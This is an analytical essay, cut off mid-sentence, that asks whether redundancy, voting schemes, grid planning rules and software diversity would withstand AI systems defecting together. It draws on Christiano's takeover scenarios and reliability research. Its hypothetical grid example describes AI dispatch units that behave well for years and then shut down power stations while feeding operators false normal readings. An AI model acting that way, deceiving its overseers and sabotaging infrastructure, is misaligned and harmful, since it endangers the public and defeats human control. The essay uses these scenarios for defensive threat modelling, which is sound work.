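# Would resilience built for random failures stop AI systems that defect together on purpose?

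## Accidents, shared causes and deliberate defection

In engineering, resilience is a system's ability to keep working while parts of it fail, or to recover soon afterwards. Power grids, payment networks, freight companies and armed forces all need it, because something in a system that large is always broken. A transformer burns out, a supplier goes bankrupt, or a bad software update takes down a data centre. Engineers prepare with spare units, networks that can be split into sections, more than one supplier, and simpler procedures to fall back on, so most faults never affect the public.

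Those measures were developed for accidents. An electrical transformer cannot choose to fail when its spare is away for repair. If AI systems come to run these functions, operators will depend on machines that can choose what to do and when. Some researchers worry about coordinated defection, in which many AI systems deliberately stop serving their operators at about the same time, by sabotage, by refusing to work or by seizing control. The question is whether protection against accidents would also work against it.

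Researchers disagree about whether AI systems will ever want to defect. Assessing resilience means assuming that they will and working out what would then happen to electricity, payments and supply lines.

### A country run by a few models

In a hypothetical country some years from now, AI systems dispatch the power grid by telling each power station, minute by minute, how much to generate so that supply matches demand. Other AI systems route freight, settle payments between banks, and plan where the army moves its fuel and ammunition. Thousands of separate instances do this work, but nearly all are copies of a handful of models. People supervise them mostly by reading summaries that other AI systems prepare.

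A monoculture is a population so alike that one flaw or one attack affects most of its members. Gradient Institute (2026) lists "monoculture collapse" among six kinds of failure that arise only where several AI agents interact. Organisations tend to treat agreement between agents as a sign that the answer is sound, as they would with independent reviewers. But if the agents all run on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose model that companies adapt to particular jobs), they may agree only because of what they have in common.

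Real grids are some way from this. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities now use AI to decide which equipment to maintain first and to forecast demand, but that uneven results and the difficulty of auditing them hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had done or why. Grids appear to be moving towards greater use of AI, though how far they will go is less clear. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools that manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and sees a risk in "growing dependency".

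The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described this setting more fully in a February 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023). (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to try to do what their makers want.) In the world he described, AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. They also do most of the monitoring, so another AI system usually notices when one behaves badly. Christiano did not think such a world was bad in itself, and expected good futures to go through this stage too, but the AI systems in it could push humans aside if they all set out to. At the time of the talk, he thought people would probably be fine if every system trained by deep learning turned on them at once.

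### The failure with no way back

*What failure looks like* (2019), which Christiano posted on the online forum LessWrong as paulfchristiano, is the best-known statement of the idea that society might reach a point of no recovery. In the slower of its two stories, AI systems get better and better at improving whatever people can measure, such as reported crime or paper wealth, while people gradually lose the things they actually wanted, without any sudden breakdown.

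The faster story is the one that matters for resilience. Training tries out enormous numbers of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Once systems understand the world in some detail, one that seeks influence will score as well as one that pursues its makers' goals, because scoring well earns a system trust and responsibility. The scores therefore can't be used to tell the two apart, and giving more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved only makes seeming well behaved a better way to gain influence.

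In Christiano's scenario, little goes wrong at first. An automated company occasionally takes money and disappears, and people fix the problem. They may fix small problems so well that they never see a medium-sized one that would alert them to the danger. Meanwhile society hands over more of its work, until it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", meaning a breakdown of many automated systems together. Systems that had behaved well to keep their positions then stand to gain more from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continuing to behave well. Christiano expected the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery is hardest. A few systems fail under the strain, which makes conditions more unusual for the rest and causes more of them to fail. In a quieter variant, military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries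 it out, and their attempts to respond run into the same problem.

The failure in this story is partly accidental. Nobody means to build a system that wants influence, and part of the cascade occurs because systems start to make mistakes in conditions far from those of their training. But the systems choose to change their behaviour at the point of no recovery. The post doesn't separate accident from choice or say how much of the failure comes from each, which leaves an engineer unsure what to prepare for.

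Readers argued over this in the comments under Christiano's 2019 post. One of them, avturchin, objected that machine-learning systems fail randomly, when they get an odd input, or slowly, by gaming whatever measure they are trained on, rather than by cold calculation. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the post matches the older idea of a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to win.

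Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubted that AI systems would coordinate in this way. Ngo argued that the most influential systems have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. Ngo compared the scenario to every national leader launching a coup on the same day, which the world might not recover from but which nobody expects, because the leaders have no way to bind themselves to such a plan. Wei Dai replied that many military commanders broke away during China's warlord era without any strong pact between them. On this view, today's leaders hold back because most would gain nothing from a coup. Ngo partly agreed, saying that coordination looked difficult among systems as powerful as companies but fairly easy among systems as powerful as countries. After rereading the post later, Ngo called it "all very vague", noted that it leaves out how well the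 AI systems must cooperate to stop humans from dealing with them one at a time, and judged the whole scenario less likely than before. Another reader, niplav, pointed out that each system has a reason to move before its rivals, but every early mover alerts the humans.

The warlords are a useful but loose comparison, since each commander had troops and territory to fall back on and a dispatch program has neither. Still, they show that a group can defect together without a joint plan. Christiano made the same point in the 2023 talk, comparing the situation to a revolt. The other systems stop or report one that defects alone, but a system that expects the others to defect has reason to join them. Cooperation and defection can both be stable, and a shock such as a war can move the systems from one to the other. Christiano called these conclusions somewhat speculative and put their likelihood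 in the tens of percent. Experiments can partly settle whether real AI systems would defect together.

### One grid, three kinds of failure

A regional grid might have three AI dispatch units, each able to run the region alone if the other two fail.

The power supply in the first unit burns out. This is an independent failure, meaning it doesn't make a fault in another unit more likely. The second unit takes over within seconds, and a technician replaces the part. The region would go dark only if two more unrelated faults occurred before the technician finished.

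In July, a heatwave arrives that is hotter than anything in the units' training data. All three units are copies of one model, so they underestimate the evening peak by the same amount and leave the same power stations switched off. They compare forecasts, find that they agree and raise no alarm. The region loses power although every machine is in working order. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several units fail together because of one shared condition, without anyone intending it. Dung and Mai (2025) apply the same reasoning to techniques for keeping AI systems safe. Developers stack several imperfect protections in the hope that one will hold when another fails, but this helps less the more correlated the failures are.

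Now suppose that the units forecast the July peak correctly but have decided to defect. They have dispatched the region for six years without a mistake and passed every annual test. They act on a night when the heat has used up the reserves, two large stations are closed for maintenance, and the last engineer who used to dispatch by hand has retired. The units shut down the remaining stations in the order that overloads the most lines, and they send the control room false readings that look normal for as long as anyone believes them. If operators switch from the first unit to the second, they give control of the grid to another unit in the scheme. This is an adversarial failure, in which an agent chooses the time, target and combination of failures that will do the most damage.

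Past records help predict some of these failures more than others. Six years of records on burnt-out power supplies give a fair idea of how many will burn out next year. Records are less useful for predicting the effects of an unprecedented heatwave, but nothing is concealing the weakness, and a milder summer may expose it first. A clean record is very little evidence against deliberate defection, because a loyal system and a patient disloyal one would both produce it. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes an imaginary company that puts many copies of one model to work. The model appears safe in every test and moves against its makers only when it expects to succeed. If they catch an attempt and train the model against it, the model probably learns to be more patient. The scenario assumes that the company takes only the obvious precautions,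 so it does not forecast what a careful developer would face.

A defecting AI system can also use the heatwave as cover. Christiano's cascade combines common-cause and adversarial failure in this way, and during the first hour operators in the control room might be unable to tell which kind they were facing.

### The four standard measures

Redundancy means having more units than the task needs, so that some can fail without stopping it. The region's second and third dispatch units are redundant, and so are power stations held in reserve. Redundancy helps only if the spare works when the main unit fails, so it reduces the risk less when their failures are more closely linked.

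Islanding is splitting a network into sections that can run alone, so that trouble in one does not spread to the others. In a power grid, a region opens the switches on the lines to its neighbours and balances its own supply and demand. A hospital that switches to its own generator is a very small island. Islanding relies on the trouble travelling along the connections that operators cut.

Vendor diversity means buying the same function from several companies. If the region buys its three dispatch units from three suppliers, one supplier's bankruptcy or a flaw in its code need not affect the other two. But all three suppliers may have adapted the same foundation model, in which case the region would have three vendors but only one model lineage. A model lineage is all the models that descend from the same base model or were trained on its outputs, whoever sells them.

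A fallback mode is a simpler way of running a system, often by hand, when the normal way fails. In a power grid, for example, control-room staff can telephone the power stations and read out a schedule from paper. This is slow and wastes fuel, but it can keep the power on in hospitals. It works only if staff still know how to do it and operators at the power stations follow the telephoned instructions and ignore the dispatch unit.

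Resilience engineering, an academic field associated with Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, also covers how people adapt to surprises nobody planned for. Its findings are especially relevant to fallback modes. Even without intent, automation can hamper a crew trying to rescue an aircraft. Drawing on aviation, Woods (2025) lists ways this happens: automation can overrule the crew, it can hide another automated system's misbehaviour, and the automatic protections against failure can fail too.

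### What "stopping" defection could mean

A measure could make defection less likely, so that the dispatch units never try it. It could limit the damage, so that if the units do try, one region loses power while the rest of the country keeps it. Or it could help people recover, by taking back the grid and restarting it without the units that defected. A diesel generator in a hospital basement limits damage, but it does nothing to restart the grid and seems unlikely to deter defection.

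Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, also separates limited damage from no recovery in its classification of loss of control. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. "Bounded" loss of control causes great harm, but people can still contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Damage limitation aims to keep an event bounded, and recovery is possible only if it stays bounded.

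In Christiano's account, society's ability to recover also affects how likely an attempt is. The systems change their behaviour when society can no longer recover, and the easier a joint takeover would be, the less it takes to set one off. A country that had shown in exercises that it could restart its grid by hand within days would therefore remove part of the motive. This would deter only systems that weigh their chances. Christiano also imagined AI systems that would be content to control a single computer for thirty seconds. A restart plan would not deter those, but they would reveal themselves early, while the damage was still small.

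## Redundancy and the assumption of independence

Engineers buy spare units because two machines seldom break at the same moment. They can calculate how much a spare improves reliability, but the usual calculation holds only if the failures are independent.

### What a spare unit is worth

Suppose each of the region's three dispatch units has a probability p of being out of action when needed. If units fail independently, the chance that all n units in a region are out at once is pⁿ. With p = 0.01, the chance of having no dispatch is one in a hundred with one unit, one in ten thousand with two, and one in a million with three, so each extra unit makes total failure a hundred times rarer.

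Nuclear engineers learned early that redundant equipment fails together more often than the assumption of independence predicts. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988) allows analysts to multiply the units' failure probabilities only where no single cause can disable several units. It cites a database of 2,654 events from 1972 to 1981, of which only 113, about 4%, were common-cause events. Yet risk studies of nuclear plants kept finding that dependent failures of various types dominated the total risk. Redundancy had already made accidents from coinciding independent faults very rare, so most of the remaining risk came from shared causes. The design researcher Don Norman retells a well-known aviation case in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). The DC-10 airliner had redundant hydraulic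 lines, but they all ran through one part of the fuselage, and an accident that destroyed that part cut every line.

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to include shared causes in the calculation. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, credit it to K. N. Fleming in 1975 and call it perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. The model splits each unit's failures in two. A fraction β comes from causes that strike every unit at once, and the rest are the unit's own. All n units can then fail together in either of two ways. A shared cause can strike, which has probability βp, or n separate faults can happen to coincide, which has probability ((1−β)p)ⁿ. Adding the two gives

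P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)ⁿ

For three units with p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.009³, or about 0.0000007. The region therefore loses all three units about one time in a thousand, rather than the one in a million that independence would imply. Almost all of that risk comes from the first term, which does not depend on n, so a fourth or a tenth unit would make no noticeable difference. To reduce the risk further, engineers have to make shared causes rarer.

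A β of 0.1, or 10%, is at the high end for ordinary equipment. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, the checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, produces values between 0.5% and 5% for the computers that trigger a safety response, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and devices such as valves. Even at 0.5%, three units would fail together about once in 20,000 times, about fifty times as often as if their failures were independent.

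The model is pessimistic in assuming that a shared cause always disables every unit, since plant records show that some units often survive. The second volume of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide therefore finds the model reasonably accurate for up to three or four units but too pessimistic for larger groups, for which it recommends models that let a shared cause disable only some of the units.

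To reduce β, engineers look for what the units have in common. Rausand and Lundteigen's list includes shared design, software, procedures, maintenance staff and location. Engineers can then keep the units apart and make them different, though independently written software can still fail together. They can also stagger maintenance. The guide from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes three pumps that technicians service a month apart, testing each one a month after its service. If a technician makes a mistake on the first pump, the test will probably reveal it before anyone repeats it on the third.

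Staggered testing works for pumps because a badly serviced pump performs badly when tested. Three AI systems that are waiting to defect would each pass, so staggering their tests would not expose them.

### Three copies of one model

If one AI model runs all three dispatch units and it defects, all three units defect. The probability of losing them all is therefore d, the probability that the model defects, whether the region has three units or three hundred. In the beta-factor model, this amounts to setting β to 1 for this cause of failure. The table compares the three cases, using a 1% chance that a unit fails and, purely for illustration, a 1% chance that the AI model defects.

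| Units | All fail, independent faults | All fail, β = 0.1 | All defect, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The last column assumes that all the copies make the same decision. This is a simplification, because each copy responds to its own data, and one that sees a calm grid in the north might keep working while another in the south defects. Such differences would make the chance of losing all the units lower than d. But an operator can't rely on them, because nobody designed them or knows how large they are. They may also disappear when they matter most, since every copy would see the same heatwave or war.

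Engineers also have no good way to estimate d, because they get p and β from records of past failures, and a model that has never defected has no such record. Whatever the value of d, the spares do not reduce it. They still protect the region against burnt-out power supplies, which is a reason to keep them.

### Voting among units that may lie

The region's engineers could connect all the units at once and have them vote, so that the honest units outvote a lying one. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, and their solutions, unlike most reliability engineering, account for malice.

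In their classic 1982 paper *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease imagined generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some are traitors who may send different messages to different colleagues. Engineers now call a system Byzantine fault tolerant if it keeps working correctly even when some of its units send conflicting messages to the others.

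Three units can't reliably agree if one of them lies. Suppose unit A is supposed to pass the same instruction to B and C. B hears "raise output" from A, but C reports hearing "lower output". Either A told them different things or C is lying, and B can't tell which. Adding a fourth unit, D, solves the problem. If A is honest and C lies, B gets "raise" from A and D and "lower" from C, and follows the majority. If A is the liar, then B, C and D are all honest, so they exchange what they heard, end up with the same three reports and reach the same decision. In general, tolerating f liars takes 3f + 1 units, so two liars require seven units and three require ten. If the engineers had a trusted machine to count the votes, 2f + 1 units would be enough, because the f + 1 honest units would outvote the f liars.

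The result is strong because it holds however cleverly the liars behave, even if they share a plan and choose the worst moment to act. But it assumes there are at most f of them, and the mathematics provides no way to check that assumption.

If each unit has an independent 1% chance of being a liar, four units contain more than one liar about one time in 1,700, and seven units contain more than two about one time in 29,000, so adding units works well. If all the units run the same model and the model has a 1% chance of defecting, the vote fails one time in a hundred with either four units or seven. Rausand and Lundteigen find the same pattern in ordinary equipment. The common-cause term in their formula is identical for a pair of units where either is enough and a trio where two must work.

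Voting can do harm when more units lie than it can tolerate. Suppose the region runs three copies of one model and, as a check, a fourth unit on an unrelated model. If the copies defect together, they outvote the fourth unit three to one. An operator who follows the usual practice of disconnecting whichever unit disagrees with the rest will then disconnect the only one that has not defected.

### The N-1 rule and an attacker who chooses

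The dispatch units control a grid that has redundancy of its own. Planners design it by the N-1 rule, under which a grid with N elements in service must be able to survive the loss of any one of them. In North America the standards come from NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Category B in one of its older standards, NERC's *System Performance Following Extreme BES Events*, covers events that cost the grid one generator, one transmission circuit or one transformer. (BES stands for bulk electric system.)

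A region with 1,000 elements has a manageable 1,000 single losses to study. It also has 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 possible pairs, more than 166 million sets of three and about 41 billion sets of four, so planners examine only a selection of these. *Contingency Category Comparison*, a table of old and new categories from the California grid operator, CAISO, includes several kinds of multiple failure, such as two overlapping single losses, or a fault followed by a circuit breaker that sticks. NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* also cover two neighbouring circuits that hang from the same towers, since one collapse would bring down both. Such pairs are included because an accident could plausibly produce them.

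That is a sensible way to plan for accidents. If exactly one of the 499,500 pairs would black out the region, two elements that fail at random will be that pair about once in half a million double failures, so planners might reasonably spend their money elsewhere. An attacker who knows which pair it is will hit it the first time. The N-1 rule also benefits from the time that usually passes between accidents, which lets operators rearrange generation after one loss so that the grid can survive another. In one category of CAISO's table, operators adjust the system after a generator fails and before the next element does. An attacker who takes out both elements in the same second leaves no time for that adjustment.

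NERC's current rules focus explicitly on accidents. The standard's stated purpose is a grid that works reliably after a wide range of "probable Contingencies". If a study shows that the grid would not meet the requirements after one of the listed planning events, the planner must produce a plan to correct the problem. The standard also has a second list, of extreme events. If the planner finds that one of these would cause cascading outages, the planner must evaluate possible remedies but does not have to adopt any.

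Researchers have studied the attacker's side as the N-k problem, the problem of finding which k elements would do the most damage if the grid lost them together. Bienstock and Verma (2009), in *The N-k Problem in Power Grids*, treat it as a game. A fictional attacker first removes a few power lines. A controller then chooses which generators to run, how hard to run them and which customers to cut off, so as to meet as much demand as possible. The attack succeeds only if it defeats every response open to the controller. Checking every combination is impractical even for small k, and Bienstock and Verma found sets of two to five lines both the most relevant and the hardest to analyse. They also warn that a good result for one value of k may not hold for the next. In one of their examples, an attacker who removes two lines can cut the power delivered by no more than 5%, but one who removes three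 can cut it by half.

Some of this work has since moved back towards accidents. *Credible Interdiction for Transmission Systems* (2019) cites advice from NERC that such studies should consider only "credible" combinations of elements, since many of the worst combinations are very unlikely to fail at the same time. The paper therefore limits which elements its attacker can target together, for instance to those near one another. This restriction is reasonable for storms and for saboteurs on foot, but not for a dispatch system that can reach every power station in the region over the same network.

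The grid has some protection because attackers, too, find it hard to identify the worst combination of outages. After a sudden loss, automatic equipment may disconnect more lines and generators within seconds, and *A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures* (2026) says that when these effects are included, existing techniques only begin to address the problem. But an attacker needs only a combination that does enough damage, and an AI system that has dispatched the region for six years has a detailed model of the grid, live measurements and a long record of how the grid reacts to disturbances.

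In the game that Bienstock and Verma describe, a loyal controller responds to each attack as well as anyone could. If the AI dispatch units defect, they are both attacker and controller, choosing which lines to lose and then which generators to run. The studies then overestimate how much of the grid would survive, unless people can quickly take over as controller.

### Random and targeted losses in networks

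The difference between accidents and attacks also appears in a more general setting. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two kinds of simulated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, every node had roughly the same number of links. In the second, called scale-free, most nodes had one or two links and a few hubs had many. The researchers removed nodes either at random or starting with the most connected, and measured the average length of the shortest path between the remaining nodes.

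Random losses barely affected the scale-free network. With 5% of the nodes gone, the average path was as long as before, because a random choice nearly always lands on a node with few links. When the researchers removed the best-connected 5% instead, the average path doubled in length, and the network broke into fragments once they had removed about 18% of the nodes this way. In the more even network, random and targeted losses had similar effects. The Internet of the time behaved like the scale-free network. Losing 2.5% of its nodes at random had no effect on path length, but losing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. Albert and colleagues concluded that networks gain this tolerance of errors by becoming more vulnerable to attacks.

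Several researchers applied this directly to power grids, even though electricity does not travel along the shortest path. When a line fails, its power spreads over all the remaining routes and may overload a line far away. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested how much this matters. They removed up to ten nodes from each of 40 areas of the grid in the eastern United States and from a standard test network, then compared the purely geometric measures with the size of the blackout in a simulation of cascading failure.

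The geometric measures were poor guides to individual cases. One of them counts how many generators a place can still reach, and its correlation with blackout size was only about 0.48. Many disturbances that scored as minor on this measure caused very large blackouts. The best nodes for an attacker to choose also depended on the measure. Judged by path length, they were the nodes on the largest number of shortest routes, but in the blackout simulation, removing the nodes that carried the most power caused the worst losses.

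So a grid operator can't use the network models of 2000 to decide which substations to protect. Their broader finding, that targeted failures do more damage than random ones, held up in the more realistic simulation. Losing ten random nodes caused an average blackout of 20%, compared with 72% for losing the ten nodes that carried the most power. Each area had between 336 and 1,473 nodes, so ten was at most about 3% of them. Hines and colleagues simplified the physics to make the calculations possible, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the difference between them. They suggested that defending the busiest and best-connected substations would probably be cost-effective. Fences and guards there would do little against a dispatch system that already has permission to operate the equipment inside.

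### When more guards mean less security

In all these cases a spare is at worst useless, but Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued that a spare can also be harmful. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. In his article on the proposal, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that more guards could make the facilities less secure in three ways.

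The most serious problem with redundancy is common-mode failure, in which one fault disables everything. A second engine protects an aircraft if the first one stops, but each added engine could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, each added guard could be an insider who works for the attackers. If each guard independently has a 1% chance of being an insider, the probability of at least one insider among n guards is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1% for one guard, 9.6% for ten and 18% for twenty.

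Sagan's second mechanism is shirking, in which people take less care because they expect others to do the job. Norman suspects that it played a part in the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, whose switches were installed upside down although more than 100 people had reviewed the design. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer. For example, drivers who wear seat belts may drive faster. A grid company with three dispatch units that always agree might well stop training people to dispatch by hand.

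The insider calculation also applies to AI systems, but copies of one model are not independent. A standby dispatch unit that can operate the region's switches is like an extra guard with a key. It can replace a unit that stops working, but it can't undo what a hostile unit has already done. If ten separately recruited guards each have a 1% chance of being an insider, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one is and practically no chance that all ten are. With ten copies of a model that has a 1% chance of being disloyal, there is only a 1% chance of any insider, but then all ten are insiders. The copies are safer if a single traitor can cause a disaster, but separate recruits are far safer if the loyal majority can contain one traitor. Power grids probably contain both cases, since one unit with full control of the switches could black out a region, while a unit that only advises could not.

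Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard University, accepted that guards are not interchangeable parts but doubted that Sagan had shown larger forces to be worse. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) examined Sagan's numerical example of shirking, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so that in a force of six nobody does anything. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force's effectiveness then peaked much higher than in Sagan's version, and it eventually declined but never collapsed. With a reduction of 5%, effectiveness approached 100% and stayed there. No public data showed which version was right, and Bunn proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear facilities already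 stage.

Bunn also argued that a larger guard force helps against insiders. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but if there are twenty guards, one defector makes little difference. A larger force also has enough people to ensure that nobody does a critical job alone. These are good arguments about human guards, but they depend on the other nineteen being loyal. Twenty copies of one model may not meet that condition, because whatever made the first defect could make the rest defect too.

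In other replies, Yellman said that Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy, and Apostolakis questioned whether extra guards count as redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tried to settle the matter with a computer simulation. In the model, which an earlier conference version describes in detail, managers start with eight guards where they need ten and keep hiring as long as they feel less secure than they want to be. With none of Sagan's mechanisms switched on, security rises to the target and stays there. When the simulation includes insiders, security improves at first and then falls, and the managers respond by hiring more guards, which makes it worse. Shirking wastes money and deepens the fall that insiders cause, but does not cause a fall by itself. Overcompensation does not cause one either, but it uses up the safety margin, so a small amount of infiltration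 does more harm.

The simulation supports Sagan on insiders less firmly than this suggests. Ghaffarzadegan had no data on how often attackers infiltrate a guard force, and instead assumed that the chance rises twentyfold once the force is a fifth larger than its supervisors can handle. With an assumption that steep, hiring more guards was very likely to backfire in the model. The result shows that Sagan's mechanism is coherent and can be strong, but not how strong it is at any real facility.

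The assumption does point to a remedy. Ghaffarzadegan recommends that managers expand supervision as they hire, and the simulated facilities did better when they followed this policy. A grid company could do the same as it adds dispatch units, if its supervisors are independent of those units. In the hypothetical country, the human supervisors mostly read summaries written by other AI systems. If those systems run on the same model as the dispatch units, expanding supervision adds more copies of the model the company is worried about.

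## Software diversity as a defence

A grid company could make its supervisors more independent of the dispatch units by running the two on different software. Security specialists have argued for more than twenty years about how much protection such diversity gives. They were considering ordinary computers and human attackers, but their evidence also bears on AI systems.

### The case against a Windows monoculture

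In 2002, 94% of the operating systems sold to American consumers were Microsoft Windows. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that this uniformity endangered whole societies, because power, banking and emergency services all depended on networked computers.

Geer and colleagues worried mainly about worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. A worm that gets into one Windows machine through a flaw can use the same flaw to get into nearly any other, without having to identify its target. Each infected machine then attacks more machines. Geer and colleagues called this cascade failure, and gave the Nimda and Slammer worms as examples. Slammer used a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier, but many users had not installed the patch. Operators of critical infrastructure were especially slow to install patches, because a hasty one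 might break an essential system.

Spare computers do little against a worm that can reach them all, so Geer and colleagues recommended using more than one kind of system. They proposed that no operating system should run more than half the computers in any critical industry or in government. They also wanted Microsoft to make it easier for customers to leave Windows, by publishing the details other companies needed to make compatible software and by offering Office on rival systems.

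The report soon became politically controversial, though this doesn't affect whether its argument is correct. Its publisher was a trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft during the company's antitrust case, and Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* suggested that partnering with the association may have undermined the authors' independence. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security company @Stake.

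Later in 2003, Geer restated it in *Monoculture*, a published exchange with Dave Aucsmith. Geer thought only two kinds of attack could threaten a nation. One is an attack on something unique and essential, such as the radar that guides aircraft into an airport. Its owners can protect it if they spend enough. The other is an attack that causes cascade failure, and Geer saw no answer to that except diversity.

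A power grid dispatched by copies of one AI model would be exposed in both ways, because it is essential and its controllers are identical. It would also lack one protection that computer networks have against worms. A worm has to travel between machines, so network operators can slow it by filtering traffic. Copies of one model could defect without communicating, so there may be no message for a filter to catch.

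### Costs and weak points

Aucsmith replied that diversity costs money, because a company with several kinds of computer has to buy, maintain and write programs for each. Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their fleets to save money, rather than flying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one. This makes sense for an airline, whose passengers can usually fly with a competitor if its fleet is grounded. But people who lose their electricity can't switch to another national grid, so the public has more reason to pay for diversity than the company running the grid does.

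Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, returned to the subject in a 2010 debate with Marcus Ranum, an early critic of the report. By then Schneier saw three flaws in the original argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, he first accepted Ranum's 2003 point that computers running the same operating system still differ a good deal, because they have different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and patches. The Storm worm infected between one and ten million of the more than a billion machines it might have reached, or 1% at most.

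The second flaw was that the report had played down the cost of diversity. Schneier thought one operating system set up by experts was far safer than two set up by people who knew each less well. The third flaw was that a company can manage only a little diversity. South American farmers grow hundreds of kinds of potato, but a company might run two operating systems, which Schneier considered little better than one. Two could even be worse, because an attacker can enter through the weaker one.

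Ranum's point about everyday differences applies only partly to AI. Separate firewalls and settings would make it harder for an outsider to take over every dispatch unit. They are much less likely to help if the problem is in the model, because every unit runs the same one.

Whether a second system helps or hurts depends on the kind of attack, as a group of specialists concluded when the US Air Force planned to put almost identical software on all its desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider summarised their 2007 workshop in Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*. They divided attacks into three classes:

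- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone set up a machine. A monoculture is safer against these, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully and use it everywhere.
- Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself. A monoculture is more dangerous here, because every machine has the same errors.
- Trust attacks exploit the access that machines on the same network give one another. Diversity makes these easier. The attacker can choose whichever machine has a convenient flaw, break into it and use its access to reach the others.

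Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead with its monoculture and add automatic methods to make each copy slightly different. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) made the same case to a wider audience. The advice rested on a belief that configuration attacks were the most common, but the workshop had no data to confirm this. Birman and Schneider also expected attackers to move to the other two classes of attack once the easy configuration mistakes were gone.

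As with guards, the value of diversity among dispatch units depends largely on whether one bad unit can cause a disaster. Diversity helps where several units must agree before a command takes effect, but only if their models fail independently.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers had hoped since the 1970s that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the answer most of them give. If the versions fail independently, a system built from three mediocre programs can be very reliable.

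Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two American universities to write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They accepted each of the students' 27 versions only after it had passed 200 test cases. They then ran every version on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

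Six of the 27 versions never failed, and on average a version failed on about 0.07% of the test cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as the 126 or so that Knight and Leveson's figures imply for independent failures. On two cases, eight versions failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes without consulting each other. Four compared angles by comparing their cosines, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Another part of the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Sharing a teacher did not explain this, because every common fault that Knight and Leveson analysed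 appeared in versions from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made mistakes that others made.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained of inaccurate statements about their work. They had said in the original paper that the result might not hold for other problems. The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience.

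Diversity still had some benefit in the experiment. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that Knight and Leveson also calculated how every possible trio of their versions would have performed with majority voting. On average, the trios were about ten times as reliable as single versions. But some trios were considerably worse than some single versions, so an engineer who built one particular trio could not be sure of the improvement.

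### Why separate programs fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), published a year before the journal paper on the experiment, explained mathematically why this should happen. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Of all the programs that programmers might write for the job, let θ(x) be the proportion that would fail on input x, which is called the difficulty of the input.

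Suppose two teams write their programs with no contact at all. For a particular input x, each program fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². To find how often both fail in use, average θ(x)² over all the inputs that the programs will meet. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, which measures how widely the quantity varies. Therefore

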